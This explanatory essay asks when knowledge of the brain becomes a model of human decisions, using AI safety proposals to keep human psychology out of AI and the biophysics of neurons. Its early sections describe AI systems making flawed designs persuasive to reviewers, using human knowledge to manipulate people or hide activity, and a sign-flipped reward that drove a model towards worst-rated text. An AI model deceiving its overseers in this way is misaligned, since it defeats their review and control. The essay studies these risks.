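# Molecular, systems and cognitive neuroscience: where knowledge of the brain becomes a model of human decisions

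## The proposal to keep human psychology out of an AI, and the three tiers of neuroscience

Neuroscience is the study of the nervous system, and researchers commonly divide it by scale. Molecular and cellular neuroscientists study nerve cells and their parts, such as the proteins in a cell's membrane. Systems neuroscientists study groups of connected cells. Cognitive neuroscientists study perception, memory and choice in people, for example by scanning their brains while they make decisions.

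The division also matters to AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from powerful AI systems. Some AI safety researchers have proposed building scientific AI that contains little knowledge of human psychology. Such a system would have no human model, which is any part of an AI system that represents how people think, value or choose well enough to predict or influence them. A restricted AI is one whose developers limit its training data and tasks to a chosen domain so that it does not acquire a human model.

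Researchers already deliberately build models of humans. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes AI models trained on Psych-101, a public dataset of anonymised responses from published psychology experiments, to predict what people do in laboratory tasks. According to its ethics statement, someone could in principle misuse such a model, but training on abstract laboratory tasks limits the risk.

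### The case against human models

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued for caution about human models. Kumar was then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Garrabrant a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge outcomes, such as approving a plan after a short look. An AI that learns from human approval learns about the procedure. The harder it then tries to win approval, the worse approval can become as a measure of quality. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once someone aims at it.

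Their main example is an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Engineers first test it on data from a fake city, then on more outlandish fake data. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments. How much this should reassure the engineers depends on what the AI knows. A design that looks good probably is good if the AI knows about transit and nothing about people, but if it also knows what persuades reviewers, some designs will pass review because they are persuasive.

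Suppose, using invented numbers, that one candidate design in ten is sound, and that reviewers approve 90 percent of the sound designs and 10 percent of the unsound ones. Half of the approved designs are then sound. If the AI has learned to make unsound designs look good enough that reviewers approve 50 percent of them, only one approved design in six is sound. Kumar and Garrabrant express the idea through mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The more mutual information an AI's outputs share with its reviewers' judgement, the less independent the review is. They admit that engineers who repeatedly reject flawed designs and repair the AI will also select for flaws they cannot see, but they expect this pressure to be weaker than that from an AI that optimises directly against a human model.

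A mild version of the problem appeared seven months later in OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), where researchers trained a language model to write summaries that paid labelers preferred. The labelers worked fast and tended to pick summaries that copied sentences from the source, so the model learned to copy. This did little harm, since copied sentences are usually accurate. On news articles, only 2.5 percent of the sentences in the model's summaries were new, yet the labelers strongly preferred them to reference summaries that the researchers thought were better.

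The second argument is that a bug can change how an AI's behaviour depends on its knowledge, and Kumar and Garrabrant would rather that knowledge did not include human preferences. As a toy example, they imagine an error that reverses the sign of the AI's objective. An AI that solves puzzles would only fail at puzzles, while an AI with an accurate record of what people value would pursue the opposite. The OpenAI team made almost exactly this mistake. Their training combined a reward for text that labelers would rate highly with a penalty for drifting away from ordinary language, and a change to the code reversed both. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but because the penalty was reversed too, the model kept writing fluent English while optimizing for the lowest possible ratings. The team had told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text,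 and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

Knowledge of people can also be used to manipulate them. An AI that wanted to hide its activity or break into a secure system would benefit greatly from knowing which mistakes people make and what they overlook. An AI that faithfully encodes human values also gives hostile parties something to threaten.

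The remaining arguments in *Thoughts on Human Models* are more speculative. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might be able to suffer, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls mistreating such a model "mind crime". A model of people might also contain parts that pursue goals, because people do, but Kumar and Garrabrant think this adds only a little risk.

They acknowledge problems with the proposal. Nobody has shown how an AI that proves theorems and knows nothing of human values would lead to a good future. Every task also carries some trace of the people who designed it, even an abstract puzzle. Entanglement is how much the holder of a body of knowledge can learn from it about human psychology, whether directly or by inference. Novels are much more entangled than puzzles.

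### The behaviorist genie and STEM AI

An older version of the proposal is Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*. Arbital was a website where Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Paul Christiano and others wrote about AI alignment, around 2015 to 2017 according to LessWrong's *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*. A genie is an AI that carries out limited tasks on command. The behaviorist kind understands material objects and technology very well but may represent minds only through an approved class of models, with a cap on detail. The name alludes to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, which avoided talk of inner mental states. The hope is that such an AI would be worse at deceiving its programmers and less likely to simulate beings who can suffer, yet still able to do important work. According to Arbital, the designers may need a reliable way to notice every attempt to model a human, including attempts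 to model something that humans have partly affected. This requirement is especially awkward for neuroscience. Christiano, in a comment on the article, said it would be shocking if people accepted so large a loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. He also thought that if an AI became dangerous when it started to think about people, something deeper was wrong with it.

The best-known design of this kind is STEM AI, one of the proposals that Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, assessed in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). The AI trains only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, while its developers use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting what a neural network computes, to check that it considers nothing outside that sandbox. Hubinger gives protein folding and nanotechnology as examples of problems with large economic or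 medical benefits. He sees two main weaknesses. An AI that stays inside its sandbox might still build another AI that does not. And because its safety comes from ignorance of people, it cannot help align other AI systems with what people want, so it could give the world powerful technology without making the next AI any safer. Hubinger suggests that developers might ease this second problem by having the AI work on whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour, but he is unsure whether that would work.

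STEM AI departs sharply from today's leading models, which learn from enormous quantities of human writing. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* warns that models trained to predict such text may come to imitate human drives, including self-preservation. The nonprofit LawZero addresses that danger differently in *The Scientist AI*, which describes a system that has no goals of its own but retains much of the knowledge of people. The system estimates probabilities and explores hypotheses. It learns from claims labelled with their sources, so it must keep track of who said what.

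### What Garrabrant and Shah disagreed about

In February 2021 Garrabrant discussed the proposal in a recorded conversation with Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who doubted that it was promising. Shah objected to treating human modeling as all or nothing and preferred a scale from 0 to 10. He argued that a system's place on the scale depends mainly on its task, and much less on where its training feedback comes from. Physics requires little knowledge of people, whereas sales and marketing require a lot.

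Garrabrant wanted to know whether an AI could do superhuman scientific work without models of humans. Shah thought it almost certainly could and gave the example of DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Neither the sequence nor the shape has anything to do with what people want. But Shah did not think the example would extend to science in general, because he expected an AI to learn general reasoning far more easily from people than from scratch.

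The conversation then turned to supervision. A computer can score a predicted protein shape against a measured one, but judging the reasoning behind an answer usually takes a person, and an AI trained to satisfy that person will pick up information about how people think. Shah guessed that such feedback would multiply the human information in a physics AI by ten (a number he said he had made up) and increase it by about one percent in a sales AI. Garrabrant had raised the point as a cost of human oversight. Shah also saw it as the main objection to avoiding human models, because developers who insist on an AI that knows nothing about people give up close supervision of its reasoning, and that supervision might do a great deal for safety.

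Garrabrant's reasons had changed since 2019. He now gave most weight to what inspectors might be able to see inside an AI. He thought that with about twenty years of effort they might learn to distinguish thinking about physics from thinking about people, but he had no hope that they would learn to distinguish legitimate thinking about people from manipulative thinking about people. This is a reason to exclude the whole subject, but only if inspectors can tell what falls within it. Shah accepted that a somewhat superhuman science AI would probably be safer if it knew nothing about human psychology. He was much more worried about a vastly superhuman one, because if it sought resources it would have a reason to study the people around it, and it could learn quickly. Overall, he rated a supervised approach as more than a hundred times more likely to succeed. He still favoured steering AI towards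 physics and engineering and away from sales.

### Neurons, circuits and scans

Garrabrant mentioned brain-scanning technology as a possible use for an AI without human models, and Hubinger had earlier mentioned brain emulation. Both projects would need detailed knowledge of nerve cells, and a working emulation would be about as complete a human model as anyone could build. Knowing what neuroscientists measure helps show where knowledge of the brain might become a model of human decisions.

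A neuron is a nerve cell, and a human brain has roughly 86 billion of them. At rest, the inside of a neuron is about 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. Ion channels, protein pores in the cell membrane, change this voltage by letting particular charged atoms through. If the voltage rises past a threshold, many sodium channels open and the neuron produces a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts a millisecond or two and travels along the cell's output fibre. The fibre ends at a synapse, a junction where one neuron passes a chemical signal to another. A circuit is a group of connected neurons that together compute something, such as the direction an object is moving.

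Scientists can record single spikes by placing a fine electrode beside a neuron. This usually requires opening the skull, so most such recordings come from animals, with some from patients who need brain surgery anyway. To study healthy people, scientists commonly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by several seconds. Each point in the image typically averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons.

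### One choice at three scales

Suppose a person lying in a scanner sees a choice on a screen between 50 dollars for certain and a coin flip that pays 120 dollars on heads and nothing on tails. After two seconds, the person presses the button for the certain 50 dollars.

The molecular tier, also called cellular neuroscience, covers ion channels, receptors, synapses and single nerve cells. At this scale, roughly speaking, a neuron in the person's cortex receives chemical signals at its synapses, its voltage rises, sodium channels open and it fires. Calcium then enters the far end of the fibre and triggers the release of a chemical, which crosses a gap of about 20 millionths of a millimetre and binds to receptors on the next cell. This account includes neither money nor preferences, and much the same sequence would occur if the person were looking at a blank wall or if the neuron belonged to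 a mouse.

Systems neuroscience, the second tier, studies circuits and what they compute, mostly in animals. At this scale the event involves many neurons. Some might fire faster when the sure amount is larger and others when the gamble is better, with each group suppressing the other until one prevails and a movement follows. Researchers know about such activity largely from experiments like those in which a monkey chooses between amounts of juice while electrodes record from its brain. Descriptions at this scale do include options and their values, but these are usually the values a monkey places on juice.

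The cognitive tier is the study of human perception, memory, valuation and choice together with brain measurements. A cognitive neuroscientist would show the person hundreds of similar offers, record the choices and scans, and fit a model to them. A simple model assumes that x dollars are worth x^a to this person, where a describes the person's attitude to risk. The sure option is then worth 50^a and the gamble 0.5 × 120^a. The two are equal when a is about 0.79, and the model predicts that anyone with a lower value will take the 50 dollars. For a person with a = 0.7, the gamble is worth the same as a sure payment of about 44.60 dollars. Someone who knew this could offer 45 dollars for a gamble that pays 60 on average and expect the person to accept. Knowing a therefore helps someone predict the person's choices and profit at the person's expense, although how much predictive power makes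 a human model is a separate question.

### Why neuroscience is a harder test

In physics and protein folding, information about people comes in mostly indirectly, through the choice of problems or the style of the textbooks. A developer could in principle remove much of it without losing any of the science. In neuroscience, people are part of the subject. The ion channels in the account above are in the brain that made the choice, and many scientists study them because they want to treat pain, depression or addiction. A developer who removed everything connected with human thought and behaviour would also remove the reason for much of the research, and perhaps some of the evidence.

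AI already works near the boundary. AlphaFold has helped the molecular tier by predicting the structures of ion channels from human neurons, apparently without learning anything about how people choose. However, a protein's shape is far from a cell's behaviour, which is itself far from a decision. Shah's rule that the task determines the amount of human modelling is clear at the two extremes. Predicting the shape of a channel requires almost none, and predicting whether a person takes the 50 dollars is human modelling by definition. The rule's implications are less clear for an AI that predicts how a monkey's neurons weigh two amounts of juice, or for one that simulates so many synapses so accurately that the simulation begins to choose.

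## What counts as a model of human decision-making

A human model must represent people well enough to predict or influence them, but this requirement leaves some cases unclear. An AI that predicts how a monkey chooses between amounts of juice has learned something about choosing, though perhaps nothing about people. *Thoughts on Human Models* uses the term broadly, for models of what people approve of and for models that imitate other parts of human thought or behaviour. Its clearest example, a machine-learning model that accurately predicts whether people will approve of a described outcome, is a human model on any reasonable definition. Neuroscience produces less obvious cases, because knowledge of how brains make decisions can be of several quite different kinds.

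### Five kinds of knowledge

Consider again the person in the scanner who took 50 dollars rather than a coin flip for 120. An AI could have any of five kinds of knowledge that bear on this choice:

- Knowledge of parts: sodium channels open when a neuron's voltage passes a threshold.
- Knowledge of a general procedure for choosing: a chooser gives each option a value and takes the option with the higher one.
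- Knowledge of the settings of that procedure in humans: the number that describes attitude to risk usually falls within a certain range in people.
- Knowledge of what people want and believe: people want money, and they think a coin lands on heads half the time.
- Knowledge of one individual: this person would give up the coin flip for 45 dollars.

An AI can have one kind without the others, just as a shopkeeper may know a regular customer's tastes without any theory of choice, and a mathematician may know such a theory without data on anyone.

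### Three tests

Three tests help to decide whether a body of knowledge amounts to a human model.

Knowledge passes the prediction test if it lets its holder predict human choices in new cases better than they could without it. AI models trained on large collections of human choices, such as Centaur, are designed to pass this test.

Knowledge passes the influence test if it shows how to change what people choose. *Thoughts on Human Models* says one use of a psychological model is to work out how people might respond to different behaviour from the AI. A system that can predict a person's response to each of ten messages can use those predictions to send the one that gets a particular response. This is why Kumar and Garrabrant wrote that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space".

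Knowledge passes the specificity test if it is about humans in particular and would not apply equally well to a rat, a computer program or an ideally rational agent. Without this test, arithmetic would count as a model of human decision-making, because anyone who knows that ten is more than five can predict that nearly everyone prefers ten dollars to five.

Knowledge counts as a human model if it passes the specificity test and at least one of the other two tests. Knowledge too general to pass the specificity test can still help an AI deal with people, so it contributes to entanglement.

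### The drift-diffusion model

The standard example of a general procedure for choosing is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff developed for quick decisions between two options. Suppose someone has to judge whether a screen shows more white pixels or more black ones. According to the model, the person takes in noisy evidence from moment to moment and keeps a running total, which starts at zero. If the total reaches an upper bound at +a, the person answers "white". If it reaches a lower bound at −a first, the person answers "black". (In the earlier gambling example, a stood for attitude to risk. Here it is the distance from the start to each bound.) During a short time dt, the total x changes by

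dx = v dt + s dW

The drift v is the average rate at which the evidence favours white, s is the amount of noise, and dW is a fresh random step. Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, give the probability that the total reaches the wrong bound first. When the total starts at zero, their formula simplifies, and the probability of the upper choice is

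P(upper) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va/s²))

With a = s = 1, a drift of 0.1 gives about 55 percent and a drift of 1 gives about 88 percent. The average decision time is (a/v) × tanh(va/s²), which comes to about 1 second for the weaker drift and 0.76 seconds for the stronger one. Doubling v, a and s together changes neither the choices nor the times, so researchers usually set s to 1.

Researchers can't use the formula to predict a person's choices until they have estimated v from that person's responses. Every percentage between 0 and 100 corresponds to some value of v, so the formula fits a person who answers "white" 70 percent of the time (v = 0.42) as well as one who does so 30 percent of the time (v = −0.42). Once researchers have estimated v, they can test predictions from the formula, for example that doubling the distance to the bounds squares the odds of the upper choice. If the person who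 answered "white" 70 percent of the time became twice as cautious in this sense, they should answer "white" 84 percent of the time.

*Systematic Parameter Reviews in Cognitive Modeling* (Tran, van Maanen and colleagues, 2021) collected estimates of these settings from 158 publications. With *s* = 1, most of the 1,893 drift rates cluster around 1.76, and the full distance between the bounds is typically about 1.4, so *a* is about 0.7. In the formula, these values give an accuracy of about 92 percent and a decision time of about a third of a second, plus 0.44 seconds to see the screen and press the button. This is only a rough composite, because the estimates come from very different tasks and the drift rates range from 0.01, where people are almost guessing, to 18.51, where they almost never make a mistake. To predict choices in a particular task, an AI would need settings for that task or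 one much like it.

The settings also differ between people. *Mental speed across the life-span* (von Krause, Radev and Voss, 2022) fits the model to data from nearly 1.2 million people who took an online test that involved sorting items into categories. Average drift rose until about age 30 and fell noticeably only after about 60, while caution increased from about age 20. People of the same age varied greatly, so age is a poor substitute for measuring the individual. Fitting the model to so many people was practical because neural networks produced the estimates. Standard methods would have taken well over a year.

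In *The diffusion model's drift rate parameter primarily reflects efficiency, rather than speed*, Weigard, Molloy and colleagues (2026) cite repeated findings that people with a high drift rate on one task tend to have a high drift rate on others, and that drift rate is closely related to general cognitive ability. They argue that it mainly measures how well someone separates relevant from irrelevant information. Knowing a person's drift rate would help predict how many mistakes they make on a new task, but it reveals little about what they want.

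*A reinforcement learning diffusion decision model for value-based decisions* applies the diffusion decision model to choices between things people value. These decisions are fast and accurate when a very good option is paired with a very bad one. The drift in these choices depends partly on how much more the person values one option than the other, so an AI that knows typical human bounds and noise, but not what people value, cannot predict the direction of the drift.

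The model also passes the influence test, because its settings correspond to things that other people can change. In *Are you confident enough to act?*, participants judged the direction of moving dots, and instructions to favour speed or accuracy changed their caution. In a second task, a cue before each picture of a face or a house was meant to bias them towards one answer. In the model, such a bias moves the starting point. With a = s = 1 and a drift of 1, starting halfway to the upper bound raises the probability of the upper choice from 88 to 97 percent. With a drift of 0.1, the same shift raises it from 55 to 79 percent. Someone trying to steer people's answers would therefore have the most effect where the evidence is weak.

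### Measuring knowledge in bits

Mutual information, which Kumar and Garrabrant used to describe how independent a review is, can be expressed in bits. Suppose that half of the screens have more white pixels and half have more black, so that people give each answer half the time. Someone who knows nothing about the current screen faces an even choice, which amounts to one bit of uncertainty. A predictor that is right with probability p, and gives p as its confidence, removes

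1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits of that uncertainty on average. A predictor that is right 88 percent of the time carries about 0.47 bits per choice, while one that is right 55 percent of the time carries only 0.007.

The calculation assumes that the predictor is calibrated, meaning that 88 percent of the answers it gives with 88 percent confidence are correct. Calibration matters because information theory scores a prediction by its surprise, log₂(1/q), where q is the probability the predictor gave to what actually happened. If the same predictor always gave its answers 99 percent confidence, its mistakes would be much more surprising, and the average saving would drop from 0.47 bits to about 0.19.

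Mutual information is a seriously flawed measure of what an AI knows because it doesn't account for how hard the information is to extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, since a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but anyone who can't decrypt them learns almost nothing.

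Their alternative begins with the set of prediction methods that a particular reasoner can use. One finds the method in the set that predicts an outcome with the least average surprise without the data, then the method that does so with the data. The difference between the two averages is the usable information in the data about that outcome. If the set contains every possible method, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. Usable information is often easier to measure than mutual information, which is one reason *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses it to compare what neural networks represent.

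Processing data cannot increase its mutual information with anything else, but it can increase its usable information, as decryption does. A simple, restricted AI may therefore get little use from raw recordings of thousands of responses, while a published article that reports the drift rates from those recordings gives it the result directly. Usable information about human choices comes close to a measure of entanglement, since both depend on what the holder can learn.

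### Hard cases

A lookup table of past choices can predict new ones without containing any theory. In *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) built such a table from 8,906 answers in which 179 students in Zurich put a price on 50 lotteries. For each lottery, the table predicts the average of the earlier answers. The researchers took its accuracy as the ceiling for predictions made knowing the lottery but not the person, and the accuracy of predicting the lottery's average payout as the floor. They then measured how much of the gap each theory closed. A version of expected utility theory that describes attitude to risk with a single number closed 11 percent. Cumulative prospect theory, which also allows for people giving probabilities too much or too little weight, closed 95 percent with four fitted numbers. Those numbers imply that the students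 treated a 5 percent chance of a prize roughly as if it were 10 percent, and a 90 percent chance as if it were about 61 percent.

The table passes the prediction test for new answers about the same 50 lotteries but fails it for new lotteries, so it is a very narrow human model. Fitting four numbers to the table produces a broader model, a theory that covers new lotteries. Fudenberg and colleagues could not tell whether prospect theory did so well because it describes people or because it is flexible enough to reproduce the table.

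Later work suggests that prospect theory does capture something general. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) fitted models to some groups of people and tested them on others. Flexible machine-learning methods predicted slightly better within most groups but less reliably on new ones. The paper divided each method's error on a new group by roughly the lowest error achievable there. The middle 90 percent of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory, and from 1.02 to 6.42 for a random forest, a standard machine-learning method. The difference almost disappeared when every group had priced the same lotteries. In these experiments, then, new lotteries were a harder test than new people, and a lookup table tested only on familiar questions could appear to understand people.

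A choice rule can pose a risk even without fitted values. The drift-diffusion formula needs them to predict anyone's choices, but some rules do not. Fudenberg and colleagues also studied games in which two players each pick one of three actions without knowing the other's choice. One simple rule is to pick the action with the highest average payoff, assuming the opponent chooses at random. In 359 of these games, random guessing mispredicted 66 percent of people's choices, the rule 49 percent, and a lookup table 41 percent. The rule closed about two-thirds of the gap between random guessing and the table. It could also help someone influence people. In one game, both players would receive 80 if they both chose the second action, but following the rule leads both to choose the third and receive 60 each.

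A simple computer player might follow the same rule, so the rule becomes part of a human model only with the evidence that people often follow it instead of reasoning further about what the opponent will do. An AI could contain a hundred such rules as mathematics and have no model of humans until its data showed which ones people use.

A model fitted to rats fails the specificity test, and its settings may also fail the prediction test. In *Temporal order judgment of multisensory stimuli in rat and human*, rats responded faster than people and did not slow down when the task became harder, although a careful decision-maker would be expected to. The general procedure may still carry over to people. An AI that has learned the drift-diffusion model from rats needs only some human responses to the same task to estimate the human settings, which is much less data than it would need to discover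 the procedure.

The hardest case is a file that lists every molecule in a person's brain, held by an AI that cannot simulate them. The file has very high mutual information with the person's next choice, but this AI can use almost none of it, so the file fails both the prediction test and the influence test. For an AI that could run the simulation, the file would be the basis of a brain emulation and would pass all three tests. Whether the file counts as a human model therefore depends on which system has it, so a developer who calls a dataset safe has to consider the most capable system that will ever train on it.

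Limited computing power is also less protective than it may appear, because an AI that cannot simulate a brain might still learn about the person. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a related case in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. Some patterns of cells move across the grid like objects. An observer with unlimited computing power can predict the grid by applying the rules over and over. An observer with less does better to learn what kinds of objects there are and how they behave, and so may learn structure that nobody wrote into the rules. To measure this structure, the paper considers programs that run within a time limit and selects the one that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the program and whatever it fails to predict. The length of that program is called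 epiplexity. By loose analogy, an AI trained to predict a whole brain's activity without the power to simulate each molecule might learn shortcuts, and some of those shortcuts might describe the person's habits or preferences.

### Is any threshold arbitrary?

One could object that the tests still need a threshold for "well enough to predict or influence", and that any threshold is arbitrary. If a human model began at 0.1 bits per choice, a predictor that is right 69 percent of the time when two options are equally likely would qualify, and one that is right 68 percent of the time would not. A weak predictor can also be harmful. An advantage of 0.007 bits per choice is useless for predicting one person's next choice, but it could be valuable to a company that makes a million offers a day.

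The objection is right about the threshold, and Shah's preference for a 0-to-10 scale reflects the same point. But degrees can still be ranked. For a given set of choices and a given reasoner, the drift-diffusion formula with human settings carries more usable information than the formula alone. A developer choosing between two training datasets can prefer the one that reveals less about people without saying where human models begin.

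Rankings have limits too, because they depend on which choices researchers measure. The rule that closed about two-thirds of the gap in one set of games closed 97 percent of it in another, where one action was much better than the others against a random opponent. Two bodies of knowledge could therefore swap ranks when the questions change. Measuring in bits also gives every choice equal weight. For an AI that designs a transit system, half a bit about how people judge pixels matters much less than a small fraction of a bit about which flaws the reviewers will miss, so a developer would do well to measure knowledge of the reviewers' decisions first.

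## Ion channels and synapses

Molecular neuroscientists mostly study individual parts, such as ion channels and synapses. Much of their knowledge is expressed in equations, and much of it comes from animals. A smaller body of work describes what is distinctive about human neurons, and this is the molecular work most likely to pass the specificity test.

### The resting voltage

Pumps in a neuron's membrane move sodium out of the cell and potassium in, leaving a typical mammalian neuron with about 140 millimoles of potassium per litre inside and 5 outside. If the membrane lets only potassium through, potassium ions diffuse outwards, where they are scarcer. Each ion carries a positive charge, so each one that leaves makes the inside slightly more negative, and the negative interior attracts potassium back. At some voltage this attraction exactly offsets the diffusion, and the net flow stops.

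The Nernst equation gives this voltage. Bringing a mole of ions into the cell takes an energy of RT ln([in]/[out]) because of the difference in concentration, and zFE because of the voltage E. At balance these add up to zero, so

E = (RT/zF) ln([out]/[in])

R is the gas constant, T is the absolute temperature, z is the charge on each ion (+1 for potassium) and F is the charge on a mole of ions with z = 1. At body temperature RT/F is about 26.7 millivolts, so the potassium voltage is 26.7 × ln(5/140), or about −89 millivolts. For sodium, at about 145 outside and 12 inside, the voltage is +67 millivolts.

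A real neuron rests closer to −70 millivolts because its membrane also leaks a little sodium. The Goldman equation extends the calculation to several ions, weighting each by how easily it crosses the membrane. If sodium crosses 4 percent as easily as potassium, the result is about −69 millivolts.

### One nerve impulse

In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published an equation for how a membrane's voltage changes during a spike. *CellExcite*, a paper on software for simulating excitable cells, gives it in this form:

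C dV/dt = −g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L) + I

The left side is the rate of change of the voltage V multiplied by the membrane's capacitance C, its ability to store charge. The right side contains the sodium current, the potassium current and the current of other ions that leak through all the time, followed by I, the current from an electrode or other cells. Each g is the maximum conductance for that current, and each E is the voltage at which the current stops. For sodium and potassium, E is the Nernst voltage.

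The quantities m, h and n are gates, numbers between 0 (shut) and 1 (open). The voltage sets both the level each gate moves towards and how fast it moves: dm/dt = (m∞ − m)/τ, and likewise for h and n. The powers come from the shape of the measured currents. *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels* explains that both currents began with a delay after a step in voltage but fell quickly when the step ended. Hodgkin and Huxley therefore supposed that ions could pass only when several charged particles were all in position, so that a single particle moving back was enough to stop them.

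With the mammalian values above, V − E_Na at rest is −137 millivolts. Because the sodium term has a minus sign in front of it, sodium pushes the voltage up, but very little sodium enters because m is close to zero. V − E_K is 19 millivolts, so potassium pulls the voltage down.

Suppose signals from other cells raise the voltage to about −55 millivolts. The m gates respond within a fraction of a millisecond. A rise in m from 0.05 to 0.95 multiplies m³ by almost 7,000, so sodium flows in, which raises the voltage and opens more gates. The voltage rises rapidly towards +67 millivolts but does not reach it, because h falls and shuts off the sodium while n rises and lets potassium out. The voltage then drops, often to slightly below its resting level. Meanwhile, some of the incoming charge has spread along the fibre and pushed the next stretch of membrane past its threshold. The stretch behind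 cannot fire again until h recovers, so the spike travels in one direction.

Hodgkin and Huxley fitted the equation to recordings from the squid's giant axon, a fibre about half a millimetre wide. According to *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist*, their papers never mention ion channels, because their description was purely mathematical and did not specify the structures in the membrane. Researchers have since adapted the same form of equation to many kinds of channel in many species. *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) draws on a catalogue of 3,524 models of voltage-gated channels, including 1,455 of potassium channels and 923 of sodium channels.

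### Across the synapse

When a spike reaches the end of the fibre, it opens calcium channels. Calcium is roughly ten thousand times more concentrated outside the cell than inside, so it rushes in. Vesicles, small bubbles near the membrane, each hold a few thousand molecules of a chemical transmitter, which is glutamate at most excitatory synapses in the cortex. When calcium binds to a sensor protein on a vesicle, the vesicle fuses with the membrane and empties into the gap between the cells. At several well-studied synapses, release rises with roughly the fourth power of the calcium concentration, so doubling the concentration releases about 16 times as much transmitter. Release also depends on chance, and at many cortical synapses most spikes release no transmitter.

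Glutamate crosses the gap and binds to two main kinds of receptor on the next cell, each named after a synthetic chemical that activates it. AMPA receptors open at once, let sodium in and close within a few milliseconds. They produce most of the immediate voltage change. In NMDA receptors, a magnesium ion blocks the pore at the resting voltage and leaves only if the receiving cell is already well above that voltage. An NMDA receptor therefore passes current only when the sending cell has released glutamate and the receiving cell is active at about the same time. It stays open much longer than an AMPA receptor, which matters in some models of choice, and it lets in calcium as well as sodium.

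A rise in calcium inside the receiving cell can change the strength of a synapse. A large, brief rise activates enzymes that cause the cell to place more AMPA receptors in its membrane, so the same amount of glutamate has a larger effect afterwards. Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo described this lasting increase, called long-term potentiation, in 1973. In their experiments on anaesthetised rabbits, short bursts of rapid stimulation strengthened connections in the hippocampus for hours. A smaller, slower rise in calcium tends to weaken the synapse.

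In its simplest form, the strengthening follows the rule Δw = ηxy, where w is the strength of the synapse, x and y are the activity of the sending and receiving cells, and η is a learning rate. Several experiments tie the process to learning. In 1986 Richard Morris and colleagues blocked NMDA receptors in rats, which then had trouble learning where a platform was hidden in a pool of cloudy water. In 2014 Sadegh Nabavi, Roberto Malinow and colleagues tested the link more directly. They taught rats to fear the stimulation of nerve fibres that run from hearing areas to the amygdala, a region involved in fear. The fear disappeared after stimulation that weakened the synapses and returned after stimulation that strengthened them.

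### Applying the three tests

These laws fail the specificity test because neurons in squid, mice and people all fire by the mechanism that Hodgkin and Huxley described, with different parameter values. Synapses are also similar across mammals. In *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, Mahon (2024) reviewed recordings from many species and found that the types of cortical cell, their electrical properties and their organisation into circuits are remarkably consistent.

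The laws also fail the prediction test. If an AI knew nothing else about the person in the scanner, the equations for the spike would give it zero bits of information about the choice between the certain 50 dollars and the coin flip. The learning rule, Δw = ηxy, is no more informative, because x and y are firing rates and the rule is the same whether the cells respond to money, a face or a smell.

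The influence test is a closer call, because the fear experiment changed rats' behaviour. But the researchers needed to know which fibres carried the signal that the rats had learned to fear, and they could not work that out from the laws of the synapse. Without that knowledge, someone could use the laws to make cells fire more or less, much as a local anaesthetic silences a nerve, but not to steer a person towards one of two options. Drugs and gene variants that shift behaviour are a partial exception, because researchers can observe their effects in whole people.

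### What is different about human neurons

Surgeons treating epilepsy or brain tumours sometimes have to remove healthy cortex to reach the diseased tissue beneath, and neurons in a slice of it can survive long enough for researchers to record from them. In *Enhanced Dendritic Compartmentalization in Human Cortical Neurons*, Beaulieu-Laroche, Toloza and colleagues (2018) recorded directly from human and rat dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its synapses. The human dendrites were longer, had fewer ion channels per unit of membrane and were more electrically isolated from the cell body.

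In 2021 members of the same group compared ten species, from the Etruscan shrew to humans, whose brains differ 14,000-fold in size according to *Beyond scaling*. They studied large pyramidal neurons in layer 5 of the cortex, according to MIT News' *Study finds a striking difference between neurons of humans and other mammals*. They measured two types of potassium channel and the HCN channel, which lets through both sodium and potassium. Across nine of the species, larger neurons had more channels per unit of membrane. Larger cells also have less membrane for their volume, and the two effects cancelled, so a given volume of cortex contained about the same number of channels in a shrew as in a rabbit. Humans were the exception, and *One Disorder, Two Brains* puts the channel conductance in a volume of human cortex at about a quarter of the predicted value. The researchers suggested that this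 saves energy, since cells use energy to pump back the ions that channels let through. They also suggested, without having measured it, that the human brain uses the saved energy for something else, such as more complicated connections.

An ordinary spike is the same size however strong the stimulus is. But Gidon and colleagues (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, found calcium spikes in dendrites that were largest when the stimulus was just strong enough to trigger them and shrank as it grew stronger.

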